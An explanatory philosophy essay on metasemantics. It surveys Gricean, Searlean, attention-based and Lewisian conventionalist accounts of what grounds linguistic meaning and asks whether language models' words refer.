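# Whether intentional states ground linguistic meaning, and what follows for language models

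## Semantics, metasemantics and grounding

Metasemantics is the part of the philosophy of language that deals with why words mean what they do. English speakers use "Peano" as a name for Giuseppe Peano, a mathematician who worked in Turin around 1900. Nothing in the shape of the letters makes them refer to him, so something else must. Philosophers have proposed the intentions of speakers, the conventions of a community, and the history that leads from the man to later uses of his name. They disagree about which of these determine the reference, and about what each contributes if several do.

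Suppose a student types "Peano was Italian" in a message to a friend. The sentence is about Peano, and it is true. A language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of text, then produces the same three words in answer to a question. What makes the name refer to Peano in the student's message? Does the same thing, or some substitute for it, make the name refer to Peano in the model's output?

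Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare a case of this kind with one they adapt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks just like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. But his mistake is about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano, whereas the ants have made no mistake about anyone. Since the two patterns have the same shape, something other than shape must explain the difference, and the question is whether the model's sentence is more like Luke's message or the marks in the sand.

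### What words mean, and why they mean it

The term "theory of meaning" is used for two different inquiries. One describes possible languages as abstract systems that pair symbols with aspects of the world. The other describes the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language of a particular person or population. The philosopher David Lewis (1970) distinguished them in *General Semantics* and wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

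Most of Lewis's paper belongs to the description of abstract languages, which is semantics proper. He asked what a meaning does in order to find out what sort of thing it is. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true in a given state of affairs, at a given time and place, for a given speaker. The meaning of a name determines which thing, if any, it names in those circumstances. Lewis called a package of such circumstances an index. The extension of a name at an index is the thing it names there, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. An intension is a function from indices to extensions. Lewis thought that an intension does only part of what a meaning does, because all tautologies have the same intension but plainly do not all mean the same.

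None of this explains why English pairs "Peano" with Peano. Another abstract language, just as well defined, pairs the same letters with Gödel. Both languages exist in the way functions exist, but English speakers use the one that pairs "Peano" with Peano. Metasemantics is the study of which facts make this so.

David Kaplan, who introduced the term "metasemantics", illustrated it with a Pig Latin example that García-Carpintero quotes in *Foundational Semantics I*. It is a semantic fact about Pig Latin that "ohsnay" means snow. The reason it means snow is some historical or sociological fact about how people came to use the word. Robert Stalnaker drew much the same distinction between descriptive semantics, which assigns semantic values to expressions, and foundational semantics, which concerns the facts that give expressions those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories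 of Meaning* (2010) makes an analogy with table manners. An anthropologist can record which acts a community considers rude at the table without knowing why the community lives by that code and not another.

The truth of a sentence therefore depends on the facts in two ways. In Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited*, a policeman stops a driver whose licence requires corrective lenses. The driver protests, "I've got contacts," and the policeman replies that he doesn't care whom the driver knows. Some facts determine what the driver said, and further facts determine whether it was true. Likewise, "Peano was Italian" would have been false if Peano had grown up French. It would also have been false if English speakers had always used "Peano" to name some Frenchman, even with the actual Peano still Italian.

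The distinction between semantics and metasemantics is clear enough, but philosophers still argue about which facts belong to which. One disputed case is the chain of uses that links a name today with its bearer. Stalnaker and Kaplan favour the view that the semantic value of "Peano" is simply Peano, and that the chain explains how the name got that value. Causal descriptivists make the chain part of the meaning, so that the name means something like "the individual at the far end of the history that brought this word to me". Both camps can accept the same history of the word, but they disagree about whether a speaker who uses the name thereby says something about that history.

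A semantic fact is about what an expression means, refers to or is true of, and a metasemantic fact is one in virtue of which the expression has that meaning.

### In virtue of: the grounding relation

Philosophers use "grounding" for the non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of others. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) is truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. On this occasion, the strike consists in the picketing. Its causes are earlier events, perhaps a quarrel over payroll deductions and benefits.

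Grounding is easy to confuse with causation in the case of names, because the grounds may themselves be causal. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* discusses Saul Kripke's idea that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because present uses of the name connect causally, in the right way, with its original use. Each link in that chain is causal, as when a child picks up the name from a parent. The existence of the chain grounds the fact that the name refers to Aristotle, but does not cause the referring as a further event. Most of the literature distinguishes grounding from causation, though Alastair Wilson has argued that grounding is a type of causation.

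A partial ground contributes to explaining a fact, and a full ground explains it completely. Picketing, for example, only partially grounds a strike, since the picketers must also work for the company. The fact that a bowl is brittle and the fact that drivers are on strike together fully ground the conjunction of the two. The usual definition counts a fact as a partial ground if it is a full ground, either alone or together with other facts. Trogdon and Witmer doubt this definition in *Full and Partial Grounding*. One of their cases comes from the view that knowledge requires truth and belief, but that no list of conditions built on these is enough for knowledge. If that view is right, the truth of a claim may help ground somebody's knowledge of it without being part of any full ground. The same could hold for meaning. A philosopher might show that intentions help ground what words mean but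 never find the other conditions needed for a full ground, because no such conditions exist.

Another of Trogdon and Witmer's examples has consequences for machines. Basil is a goldfish, and so is Clara. Each of these facts fully grounds the fact that something is a goldfish, and neither depends on the other. A full ground is therefore sufficient for what it grounds, but it need not be the only possible ground. So even a proof that speakers' intentions fully ground the meaning of human sentences would not show that a sentence produced without such intentions is meaningless. That conclusion needs the further premise that nothing else can ground meaning, which requires its own defence.

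According to the prevailing view grounding is a strict order. Write A < B for "A at least partly grounds B". Then:

- no fact grounds itself: never A < A (irreflexivity);
- if A < B, then not B < A (asymmetry);
- if A < B and B < C, then A < C (transitivity).

Asymmetry matters in arguments about meaning and mind because, if the meaning of a sentence helps to ground the fact that someone has a certain belief, that fact cannot help to ground the meaning of the sentence. Because grounding is also transitive, if facts about brains ground intentions, and intentions ground meanings, then facts about brains ground meanings.

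Both properties have critics. Jonathan Schaffer's counterexample to transitivity is a slightly dented metal globe. The dent helps to ground the globe's exact shape, and the exact shape grounds its being more or less spherical, yet the globe seems to be more or less spherical despite the dent. Naomi Thompson challenges asymmetry by suggesting that, given a thing's mass, its volume helps to ground its density and its density helps to ground its volume. Neither case looks much like an explanation of meaning, so someone who claims that belief and meaning ground each other would have to argue for that directly.

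Most philosophers of grounding also hold that full grounds necessitate what they ground, meaning that the grounds cannot obtain without the grounded fact, though some reject this. If the majority view is right, it explains why so much of metasemantics consists of odd imaginary cases. A possible situation in which facts of some kind obtain but the words mean nothing is enough to refute the claim that those facts fully ground meaning. It is no objection to the claim that they only partially ground it.

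### Intentional states and intentions

Many of the proposed grounds are mental, and here the vocabulary is treacherous. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. The student's belief that Peano was Italian is one, and so is her wish to have met him or her dread of an exam on his axioms. An intention, in the everyday sense of a plan or purpose, is one kind of intentional state among many. A belief is intentional in the philosopher's sense even though nobody forms it on purpose. (Lewis's intensions, with an s, are functions and not states of mind at all.)

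An intentional state's content is what it represents, and the metasemantic question arises for this content too. The student's belief and her sentence both seem to represent Peano as Italian. If it makes sense to ask what makes the sentence do so, it makes sense to ask the same about the belief. Stalnaker describes the problem of intentionality as the problem of what makes mental states have the representational properties they have. An appeal to beliefs and intentions may therefore explain the content of words with another kind of content, and philosophers dispute whether facts about mental content can be metasemantic facts at all.

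### Words, uses of words, and speakers

"Peano" is one word, though it occurs many times on this page. Philosophers call the repeatable word a type and each written or spoken occurrence a token. A type and its tokens can differ in meaning. Stalnaker explains Kaplan's theory of indexicals with the sentence "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow". The sentence type has a constant meaning, which is a rule that takes a speaker and a time to a proposition. The token that Stalnaker produced on 18 February 2002 expressed the proposition that he would fly to Canberra on the 19th. A token produced by another speaker, or on another day, expresses a different proposition.

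Some philosophers hold that whether a mark is a token of a given word depends partly on the intentions of the person using it. On that view, a program without intentions might not produce words at all, in which case the question of whether its words mean anything would not arise. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore use "word" for any concrete instance of a string of symbols, meaningful or not. In that sense language models output words, and it remains open whether those words mean anything.

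What words mean in a language (expression meaning) can also differ from what a person means by them on a particular occasion (speaker meaning). A museum visitor who mistakes a portrait of David Hilbert for one of Peano might remark that Peano looks tired. Her words are about Peano, but she means the man in the picture. Paul Grice thought that speaker meaning comes first and explains expression meaning, while Lewis gave convention the larger role, but both had to distinguish the two notions in order to relate them.

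### How a language model produces text

Engineers use "token" in yet another sense, for the units into which software divides text before a language model processes it. These units come from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and punctuation marks. (An entry in that vocabulary is a type in the philosopher's terms.) The model represents each unit as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's large models, successive layers of calculation revise each vector by mixing in information from the vectors around it, weighted by how strongly the units bear on each other. "Bank" therefore gets one vector beside "river" and a different one beside "loan". The model then computes, for every unit in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the units that actually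 come next in the training text. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next unit. Nobody has to label the text with meanings or show the model which man "Peano" stands for.

The program writes by drawing one unit at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation on the longer text. After "Peano was", the unit "Italian" might get a high probability, "born" a fairly high one, and "French" a low one above zero. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. After this first training, developers usually fine-tune the model on sample questions with good answers and on people's judgements about which of its own answers are better. A chatbot's output therefore reflects what people approved of as well as what they had written on the internet.

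### Three questions about a model's words

When people ask whether a language model "means what it says", they may be asking whether its words mean anything, whether the model means anything by them, or whether it understands them. Ordinary human cases show that these questions can have different answers. A sound engineer who knows no Polish reads a Polish sentence from a card to test a microphone. The sentence has a meaning, but she means nothing by it and does not understand it. A tourist who recites a Finnish sentence from a phrase book to ask where the station is does mean something by it, although he could not say which word means "station". A native Polish speaker who reads the same card as the engineer for the same test understands every word but means nothing by them.

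Whether the model's words mean anything is a question about expression meaning. If that meaning comes from a word's history or a community's conventions, the answer may depend very little on what happens inside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen address only part of this question, whether the words refer. They leave aside speaker reference, or whether the model itself refers to anything. On Grice's account at least, a model would need intentions directed at an audience, and so intentional states, to mean something by its words. Understanding is harder to define. The tourist has a little of it and the Polish speaker a great deal, so an answer for language models might have to say how much they understand, and of what.

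## Meaning from what speakers intend

The tourist with the phrase book means something by his Finnish sentence. He wants the passer-by to tell him where the station is, and he wants her to see that he wants this. Paul Grice thought that linguistic meaning in general comes from attitudes like these. He claimed that what an expression means depends on what speakers mean when they use it, and that what speakers mean depends on what they intend. If both claims are true and grounding is transitive, then intentions ground the meanings of expressions.

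Stephen Schiffer and Brian Loar made the theory part of a larger reduction. As Harris explains in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, they hoped to reduce facts about words to facts about what speakers mean, facts about what speakers mean to facts about psychological states, and ultimately psychology to physics. A philosopher could accept the reduction of language to psychology without knowing how to reduce psychology to physics, but the content of thoughts would then remain unexplained.

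Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by separating two senses of "mean." If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken and the bus half empty. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second, which words also have, nonnatural.

On a simple causal theory, three rings of the bell mean that the bus is full because conductors who believe it is full tend to ring three times, and the rings tend to make drivers believe it. Charles Stevenson had proposed roughly this kind of theory for language. Grice replied that when a man puts on a tailcoat, people tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean that he is. Similarly, hearing that Jones is an athlete tends to make people think Jones is tall, but being tall isn't part of what "athlete" means. Grice also objected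 that a causal theory explains only a sign's standard meaning, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he was inclined to think more basic.

### Grice's three clauses

In a later formulation that Harris quotes, a speaker means something by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, she makes the utterance intending that

1. the audience respond in a particular way, for example by forming a belief;
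2. the audience recognise that she intends this response;
3. the audience respond in this way on the basis of that recognition.

To say what she meant is to say which response she intended.

Grice required a speaker who means something to intend the audience to form a belief and also to want them to recognise that intention. He added the second condition because the first is not enough by itself. Someone might drop B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He doesn't mean by the handkerchief that B is the murderer, and his plan works only if the detective fails to recognise his intention.

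Herod's case shows why this is still too weak. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he also intends her to recognise that intention. But he is showing her that John is dead, not telling her. The head would have convinced her just as well if a servant had left it on a table by accident. The last clause requires her recognition of Herod's intention to help produce the belief, and here it does not. Grice made the same point with a husband who receives evidence of his wife's affair. A photograph will make him suspicious however he comes across it, but a drawing will do so only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

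Grice also required the response to be something more or less within the audience's control, such as a belief or an action. In his example, a man blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is meant to make him blush. All three clauses hold, but Grice didn't think the grunt meant anything, because the recognition causes the blush without giving the man a reason for it.

The clause that excludes Herod also seems to exclude some people who plainly mean something. A teacher who states the conclusion of a proof wants her students to believe it because of the proof, not because she wants them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of case, along with speakers who remind someone of what he already believes or confess it to him, and people who use words in private thought without an audience.

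Philosophers proposed many repairs, but each faced further counterexamples. By the 1980s Schiffer no longer presented the programme as an analysis of the ordinary concept of meaning. He marked his technical terms with asterisks and treated the claim that speakers mean* things by their words as empirical. Harris would go further and study the psychological mechanisms that let people communicate, giving definitions a secondary role. These changes make the programme harder to refute with odd cases, but they also turn it into a theory of how human beings communicate.

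### From one signal to a practice

Grice's bus bell can illustrate how the intentions of individuals might give an expression its meaning. Suppose that on one route, one ring is the signal for the driver to stop, two rings are the signal to go, and there is no signal for a full bus. One morning, with passengers standing on the stairs and a queue at the next stop, the conductor rings three times. She intends the driver to believe that the bus is full. She expects him to work out that she intends this, since he can hear that the signal is neither of the usual ones and can see the crowd in his mirror. She also expects him to believe it because he takes her to be telling him. He believes it and drives past the queue. The conductor has meant something by the rings, but three rings still have no established meaning.

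The next day she does it again, and the driver understands at once because he remembers. Other crews copy them. After a few months conductors on the route regularly ring three times, intending to get drivers to believe that the bus is full, and drivers expect this. Grice suggested, as a "first shot", that what an expression means is a matter of what "people (vague)" intend to bring about by it. On this suggestion, three rings now mean that the bus is full. A conductor who wants a quiet shift can lie by ringing three times when the bus has room. A child who happens to ring three times while playing with the bell means nothing by it, but the signal still has a meaning on that route.

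So on Grice's theory, an expression can have a meaning on an occasion when nobody means anything by it, provided that enough people have meant the right thing by it on other occasions. A defender of the theory still has to explain which regularities in speakers' intentions give an expression its meaning, and why people maintain them. Schiffer and Lewis appealed to convention, while Grice preferred to talk of procedures in speakers' repertoires.

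### The soldier and Humpty Dumpty

Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, describes an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War who wants to pass as a German officer. His only German is a line of poetry from school: "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" (Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?) He recites it, hoping the Italians know even less German. He intends them to believe that he is a German officer, to recognise that he is trying to tell them so, and to believe it for that reason. These intentions satisfy every clause of Grice's analysis, yet it seemed plainly false to Searle that the soldier means "I am a German officer" by the line.

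Searle concluded that meaning depends on convention as well as intention. He proposed that a speaker who uses words literally must also intend the audience to recognise his intention through the rules for those words. No rule of German connects a question about lemon trees with being an officer, so the soldier doesn't meet this condition.

The amendment threatens the reduction because it makes what a speaker means depend partly on the rules for his words. This need not be circular, since the rules could rest on what earlier speakers meant, back to people who, like the conductor on the first morning, had no rule to follow. But Searle's account still refers to the meanings of words, and Schiffer and Loar wanted an account of speaker meaning that didn't.

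Course material from the Open University suggests a weaker condition that Grice could accept: the speaker's intentions must fit what he thinks the sentence means. The soldier doesn't think the line means that he is a German officer, so he doesn't mean this by it, and only his own state of mind determines that result. The same material offers a variant on which the intentions must fit what the speaker thinks his audience takes the sentence to mean. On that variant, the soldier would again count as meaning that he is a German officer, since he is counting on the Italians to take the line that way. Even the first condition, which is the better one, relies on beliefs about what sentences mean, and the programme would need to explain those beliefs without presupposing the linguistic meaning it is supposed to explain.

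The soldier's case is a problem only for the claim that a speaker's intentions determine what he means. The line of German keeps its meaning whatever the soldier intends, and Grice can explain that meaning by what German speakers generally intend when they use those words.

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you!" to Alice, explains that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument, and claims that his words mean just what he chooses. Grice's analysis doesn't commit him to agreeing, though it may seem to. Grice held that a speaker who intends a response to rest on recognition of his intention must assume that there is some chance of this happening. Alice has no way to guess what Humpty Dumpty has in mind, as he admits, so he can't have intended her to work it out. On Grice's analysis, he therefore didn't mean a knock-down argument by "glory".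 Keith Donnellan made a similar reply in 1968, when Alfred MacKay accused him of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory. Donnellan added that he could now use "glory" to mean a knock-down argument, because readers with the story fresh in their minds would understand him.

The established meaning of a word therefore limits what a speaker can mean by it even on Grice's view, because it affects what she can reasonably expect her audience to recognise.

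### What a child must have in mind

A two-year-old who asks for milk doesn't seem to intend her father to recognise her intention, and most adults don't notice themselves doing this. Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers rarely formulate their intentions beforehand, and we credit them with intending what people normally convey by the words unless we have reason to think otherwise. We treat other behaviour the same way. A man who has just put a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket probably intends to find a light, whether or not he has thought about it.

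This helps with adults, who could form the intention if they stopped to think, but less with a child who has no concept of belief, since she could hardly intend to give anyone a belief. Keiser (2020), in *Language without information exchange*, answers by citing experiments on infants. In the best known, from 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, in some trials without the woman seeing it. The infants looked longer, as if surprised, when she reached somewhere other than where she should have believed the toy was. Other laboratories have had mixed results repeating infant studies of this kind, so these studies only weakly support the claim that toddlers have Gricean intentions.

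A better defence is that the child doesn't need these intentions. If the meaning of "milk" depends on what people in her community generally intend by it, she can use the word with that meaning before she is capable of the full intention, and adults can help her learn the practice. The difficulty then returns for the people who began the practice, because they had no earlier one to rely on.

### Words smaller than sentences

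A speaker can use "Peano was Italian" to get someone to believe something. She can't normally do this with "Peano" or "was Italian" alone, since neither expresses anything to believe. If speaker meaning depends on the beliefs a speaker intends to produce, it seems to fix the meanings of whole sentences but not of the words in them.

Grice and Schiffer tried to derive word meaning from things people do when they mean something by a sentence, such as referring to a person. Grice struggled to describe the link between a word and its object without presupposing that the word already had a meaning, which he called an "as yet unsolved problem". Schiffer had the same difficulty and by 1987 thought the attempt hopeless. Stephen Neale later found a definition that avoids this circularity. Roughly, a speaker refers to Peano with a word if she intends her audience to recognise a certain relation between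 Peano and that occurrence of the word, and partly on this basis to recognise that she is referring to him. Keiser doubts that speakers keep track of numbered occurrences of words, as Neale's definition requires, and points out that it doesn't cover words that don't refer.

Lewis and Loar took the sentence meanings as given and used a grammar to assign meanings to the words. But more than one assignment fits the same sentence meanings. Let *f* be the function that swaps Peano and Gödel and leaves everything else alone. Suppose each name now refers to *f*(*x*), where *x* is its ordinary referent, and each simple predicate is now true of a thing *y* just when the ordinary predicate is true of *f*(*y*). "Peano" then refers to Gödel, and "was Italian" is true of Gödel just when *f*(Gödel), who is Peano, was Italian. "Peano was Italian" is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as before.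 The truth conditions of such sentences can't rule out the new interpretation, even though it makes "Peano" refer to the wrong man.

Loar suggested that the right grammar is the one speakers have in their heads. Keiser objects that people could share a language while representing its grammar differently. Schiffer imagined creatures who could memorize every sentence and so speak the language without any grammar in their heads.

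Keiser's own solution is to change the response that speakers intend. On her account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends an audience to attend to that thing, at least partly because they recognise this intention. The thing can be a person or a property as well as a proposition. English speakers conventionally use "Peano" to direct attention to Peano and "was Italian" to direct attention to the property of having been Italian, so each expression gets its meaning in the same way as a sentence does. Words like "the" and "is" are an exception, since they bring nothing in particular to mind. Keiser, following Zoltán Szabó, identifies the meaning of such a word with whatever function gives the right meanings for the larger phrases that contain it.

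Keiser has a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the problem about words. People use language to inform, joke, manipulate, pray and tell stories. "North Korean archeologists have discovered an ancient unicorn lair" may induce a belief, get a laugh or start a daydream, but only if the audience first attends to its content. Appealing to attention also helps with some of the cases that are difficult for Grice's account. Someone who reminds a friend of an appointment directs his attention to something he already believes, and the teacher can direct attention to her conclusion while the proof supplies the reason to believe it. Intending to direct attention is also less demanding than intending to produce a belief, so it is easier to attribute to a young child. Private thought remains a problem, because Keiser still requires an audience.

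If this works, it rules out the swap of Peano and Gödel, because speakers don't use "Peano" to direct attention to Gödel. But that holds only if there is a fact about which man they are attending to. Keiser leaves that to a theory of mental content, and adds that causal chains probably limit which intentions speakers can form. On her account, a name's history could then affect its reference by affecting what people can think about.

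### "This" and "that"

A community's practices don't fully settle what a word like "that" refers to, since it can refer to a shell on one occasion and a horse on the next. The speaker's intention on each occasion is the obvious candidate for settling it. Nowak and Michaelson, in *Meta-metasemantics, or the Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, argue that ordinary judgements support this only sometimes. We treat speakers as having special authority about what they have said with such words, but we also think they can be wrong about it.

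Both judgements arise in a shell game, in which a player bets on which of several shells hides an object. If she waves a hand vaguely and says "that one", the natural way to find out which shell she picked is to ask her. But if she points clearly at the shell on the left, sees that there is nothing under it, and protests that she meant the one on the right, everyone will still take her to have said something about the shell on the left. This holds even if she is sincere and can prove that she confuses left and right.

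If the player's intention alone fixes the reference, it is hard to see how she could have picked the wrong shell. If her gesture fixes it, or what a normal listener would take her to mean, she should have no special authority when the gesture is vague. Some philosophers combine the two. Jeffrey King holds that a speaker refers to what she intends only if an attentive and rational listener, who knew what the participants take for granted, would recognise her intention. That gives hearers a way to recover the reference. But on such a view, a player who points at the left shell but intends the right one has referred to nothing, and Nowak and Michaelson think it obvious that she referred to the left shell.

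Nowak and Michaelson conclude that "that" can have several semantic values on one occasion, and that which of them matters depends on what we want to explain. If we want to know whether the player was sincere, we should look at the shell she intended, but to settle the bet we should look at the one she pointed to. A drawback is that "Was what she said true?" may have no answer until someone specifies why they are asking. Most philosophers in the debate assume that there must be a single answer, though Nowak and Michaelson know of no compelling argument for this.

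Their argument is about words whose reference shifts with context, and they leave open whether it extends to words with a stable meaning. Even where it applies, intentions ground only some of the things a word can refer to on a given occasion. For example, a pointing gesture and a reasonable listener might give "that" a reference even if whatever produced the word had no intentions.

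## Meaning from convention

David Lewis thought that the meanings of words rest on expectations like those behind a bus conductor's signals. A conductor rings three times for a full bus because she expects drivers to understand three rings, and they understand because conductors regularly use that signal. Four rings would have worked as well if drivers had been used to them. Similarly, on Lewis's account, a population speaks a particular language because its members maintain a convention of using it.

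In *Convention* (1969), Lewis called it a platitude that convention rules language, but W. V. Quine and Morton White had challenged this. They argued that if conventions are agreements, English speakers don't seem to have any for their words, since nobody remembers agreeing to them. Nor could the first speakers of a language have created all its conventions by agreement, because they would have needed some language to agree in. Quine and White concluded that the supposed conventions of language are only regularities in our speech. Lewis replied with a definition of convention that doesn't require agreement.

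### Languages as functions

In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis treated a language as a function from sentences to meanings. A sentence here is a string of sounds or marks, and in simple cases its meaning is the set of possible situations in which it is true.

There are very many such functions. With only two sentences and two possible states of the world, each sentence can be true in both states, in neither, or in just one of them. That gives four possible truth conditions per sentence and 4 × 4 = 16 languages. Ten sentences and ten states give 2¹⁰⁰ languages, more than 10³⁰. All of these languages exist whether or not anyone speaks them, so the question is why a population uses a particular one.

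### What makes a regularity a convention

In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the connection, one party had to call back while the other waited, but it mattered little which one called. Residents soon came to expect the original caller to call back, so original callers did. Lewis points out that other rules, such as having the older person call back, would have worked almost as well.

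Lewis called situations like this coordination problems. What each person should do depends on what the others will do, and their interests largely coincide. Such a problem has several equilibria, combinations of actions in which nobody would have done better by acting differently, given what the others did. People can settle on one without discussing it. If original callers have called back before, both parties have a reason to expect it again, and each success strengthens that expectation.

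An agreement can start a convention too, but the convention doesn't depend on anyone remembering the agreement. Lewis imagines four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them. He goes in his predecessor's direction because he knows that no one else will be searching there.

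The first definition in Lewis's *Convention* had three conditions: everyone conforms to the regularity, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. By 1975 his definition had six conditions. He allowed a few exceptions wherever a condition said "everyone".

| Condition | States of mind it mentions |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. | None, unless the regularity itself involves them |
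| 2. Everyone believes that the others conform. | Belief |
| 3. This belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform. | Belief, as a reason |
| 4. People generally prefer that everyone conform rather than everyone but one. | Preference |
| 5. Some alternative regularity could have met conditions 3 and 4, and people normally can't conform to both. | The beliefs and preferences people would have had |
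| 6. Conditions 1 to 5 are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. | Knowledge |

The fifth condition excludes regularities that people could hardly avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* lists eating, sleeping and breathing, which everyone does but not by convention. The alternative need not be equally good. A Welsh speaker may love Welsh and still be ready to use another language if all his neighbours switched to it.

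The sixth condition looks too demanding, since few people have thought about what everyone knows that everyone knows. Lewis said the knowledge could be merely potential, meaning that people could work it out if they thought hard enough.

Conditions 2 to 6 all mention states of mind, so intentional states help to ground a convention in Lewis's sense. But these states are mostly beliefs and preferences about what other people do. None of the conditions requires anyone to intend, as Grice's speakers do, that an audience recognise an intention.

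### Truthfulness and trust

According to Lewis, a population uses a language L if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, sustained by an interest in communication. To be truthful in L is to avoid uttering a sentence of L unless one believes it is true in L. To be trusting in L is to expect others to be truthful in L, and so tend to believe that the sentences they utter are true in L.

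When a student writes "Peano was Italian" to a friend, truthfulness in English requires her to believe that Peano was Italian. If the friend trusts her, he comes to believe it too. She chooses to write the sentence, and his trust gives her a practical reason to do so. He doesn't choose his belief in the same way, but her truthfulness gives him evidence for it. Lewis therefore allowed conventions to be regularities of belief as well as action, and let condition 3 cover both practical reasons and evidence.

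In 1969 Lewis required only a convention of truthfulness. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether Lewis had a good reason for later adding trust. One consideration in favour is that the student writes in English most immediately because her friend will understand it as English. Other writers' truthfulness matters to her less directly, as part of how her friend came to read that way. With trust included, the convention describes what speakers and hearers do for each other, and not just a uniformity among speakers.

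A person can break the convention and still be using the language. Lewis gives the example of a man who lies in Welsh, and adds that someone who keeps silent may be conforming to the convention without using Welsh at all. Fiction is harder to account for, because a novelist writes hundreds of sentences that neither she nor any sensible reader believes, yet neither has broken a rule of English. The convention should therefore apply only where people are using sentences to inform one another.

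Lewis also says that a child might conform without having any reason to, and so not be a party to the convention. The same would be true of a language model that produced true English sentences but had no beliefs or preferences. But the convention gives truth conditions to sentence types, and English speakers maintain it even if some things that produce English sentences aren't parties to it. So showing that a model isn't a party to the convention wouldn't be enough to show that its sentences are meaningless.

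This account goes well beyond the platitude it is supposed to explain. In *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, Jeff Speaks (2008) restates it for single sentences. Roughly, a sentence means that *p* in a group if members ordinarily utter it only when they believe *p*, ordinarily come to believe *p* when they hear it, believe that these regularities hold, and so have good reason to continue them, with further conditions like Lewis's. Speaks doubts that this is a platitude, and he seems right. Everyone agrees that "big" could have meant small, but the claim that beliefs about other people's beliefs keep it from meaning small needs a philosophical argument.

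Henry Jackman objects that Lewis's account requires speakers whose thoughts have content that doesn't depend on how their community uses words. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge have all argued that the content of our thoughts does depend on factors of this sort.

### A game with two lanterns

Lewis's own example of a signal comes from the American Revolution. *Signaling Game*, a computer simulation in the NetLogo Models Library, recounts that Paul Revere asked the custodian of the Old North Church to signal how the British army was coming. The custodian was to hang one lantern if it came by land and two if it came by sea.

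Suppose the army is equally likely to take either route, and the custodian can see which one it takes but the patriots can't. The patriots can guard either route. If they guard the right one, they and the custodian each get a payoff of 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Each side needs a plan that covers every case it might face, and each has four possible plans. The table gives the expected payoff for each pair of plans.

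| Custodian's plan | Patriots: one → land, two → sea | Patriots: one → sea, two → land | Patriots: always land | Patriots: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land → one, sea → two | **1** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Land → two, sea → one | 0 | **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the patriots ignore the lanterns and always guard the land route, they guard the right route half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In the two combinations with a payoff of 1, the patriots always guard the right route. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems.

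The payoffs give no reason to choose one signalling system over the other. If both sides swap the roles of one lantern and two, they still get 1, but if only one side does, they get 0. So the choice is arbitrary for the group but not for the custodian, who should do whatever the patriots expect. Quine wrote the foreword to Lewis's book despite his doubts about conventions of language, and he described a certain indifference as their keynote.

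The game has other equilibria. If the custodian always hangs one lantern and the patriots always guard the land route, neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. But the custodian would do just as well by always hanging two. In a signalling system, either side would do worse by changing its plan alone, and Lewis's first definition of convention requires this stricter kind of equilibrium.

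### More than one language fits

Suppose the custodian and the patriots keep to one lantern for land and two for sea. Two signals and two states allow sixteen possible languages, and being truthful and trusting does not settle which one they are using. The obvious candidate is the language in which one lantern is true only if the army is coming by land, and two lanterns only if it is coming by sea, but they are also truthful and trusting in less informative languages.

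The custodian hangs one lantern only when he believes the army is coming by land, and two only when he believes it is coming by sea. So he is truthful in any language where one lantern is true in the land case and two are true in the sea case. Each signal may also be true in the other case, which gives four languages. The patriots are trusting in all four, because anyone who believes that the army is coming by land also believes that it is coming by land or by sea. Lewis's fifth condition excludes the language in which both signals are true in both cases, since nobody could fail to conform to it. It is harder to see how his conditions exclude the two in which only one signal is informative.

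This is a small version of an objection that Jeff Speaks makes in *Introduction, transmission, and the foundations of meaning* (2009). Beliefs, as Speaks puts it, come in clumps. Anyone who believes that Lassie was a brown dog also believes that Lassie was a dog. A theory that derives a sentence's meaning from the beliefs that accompany it will give "Lassie was a brown dog" two meanings, though it has only one. Adding a requirement of mutual knowledge doesn't help, because in a sophisticated enough community, everyone knows that these beliefs go together and knows that the others know it.

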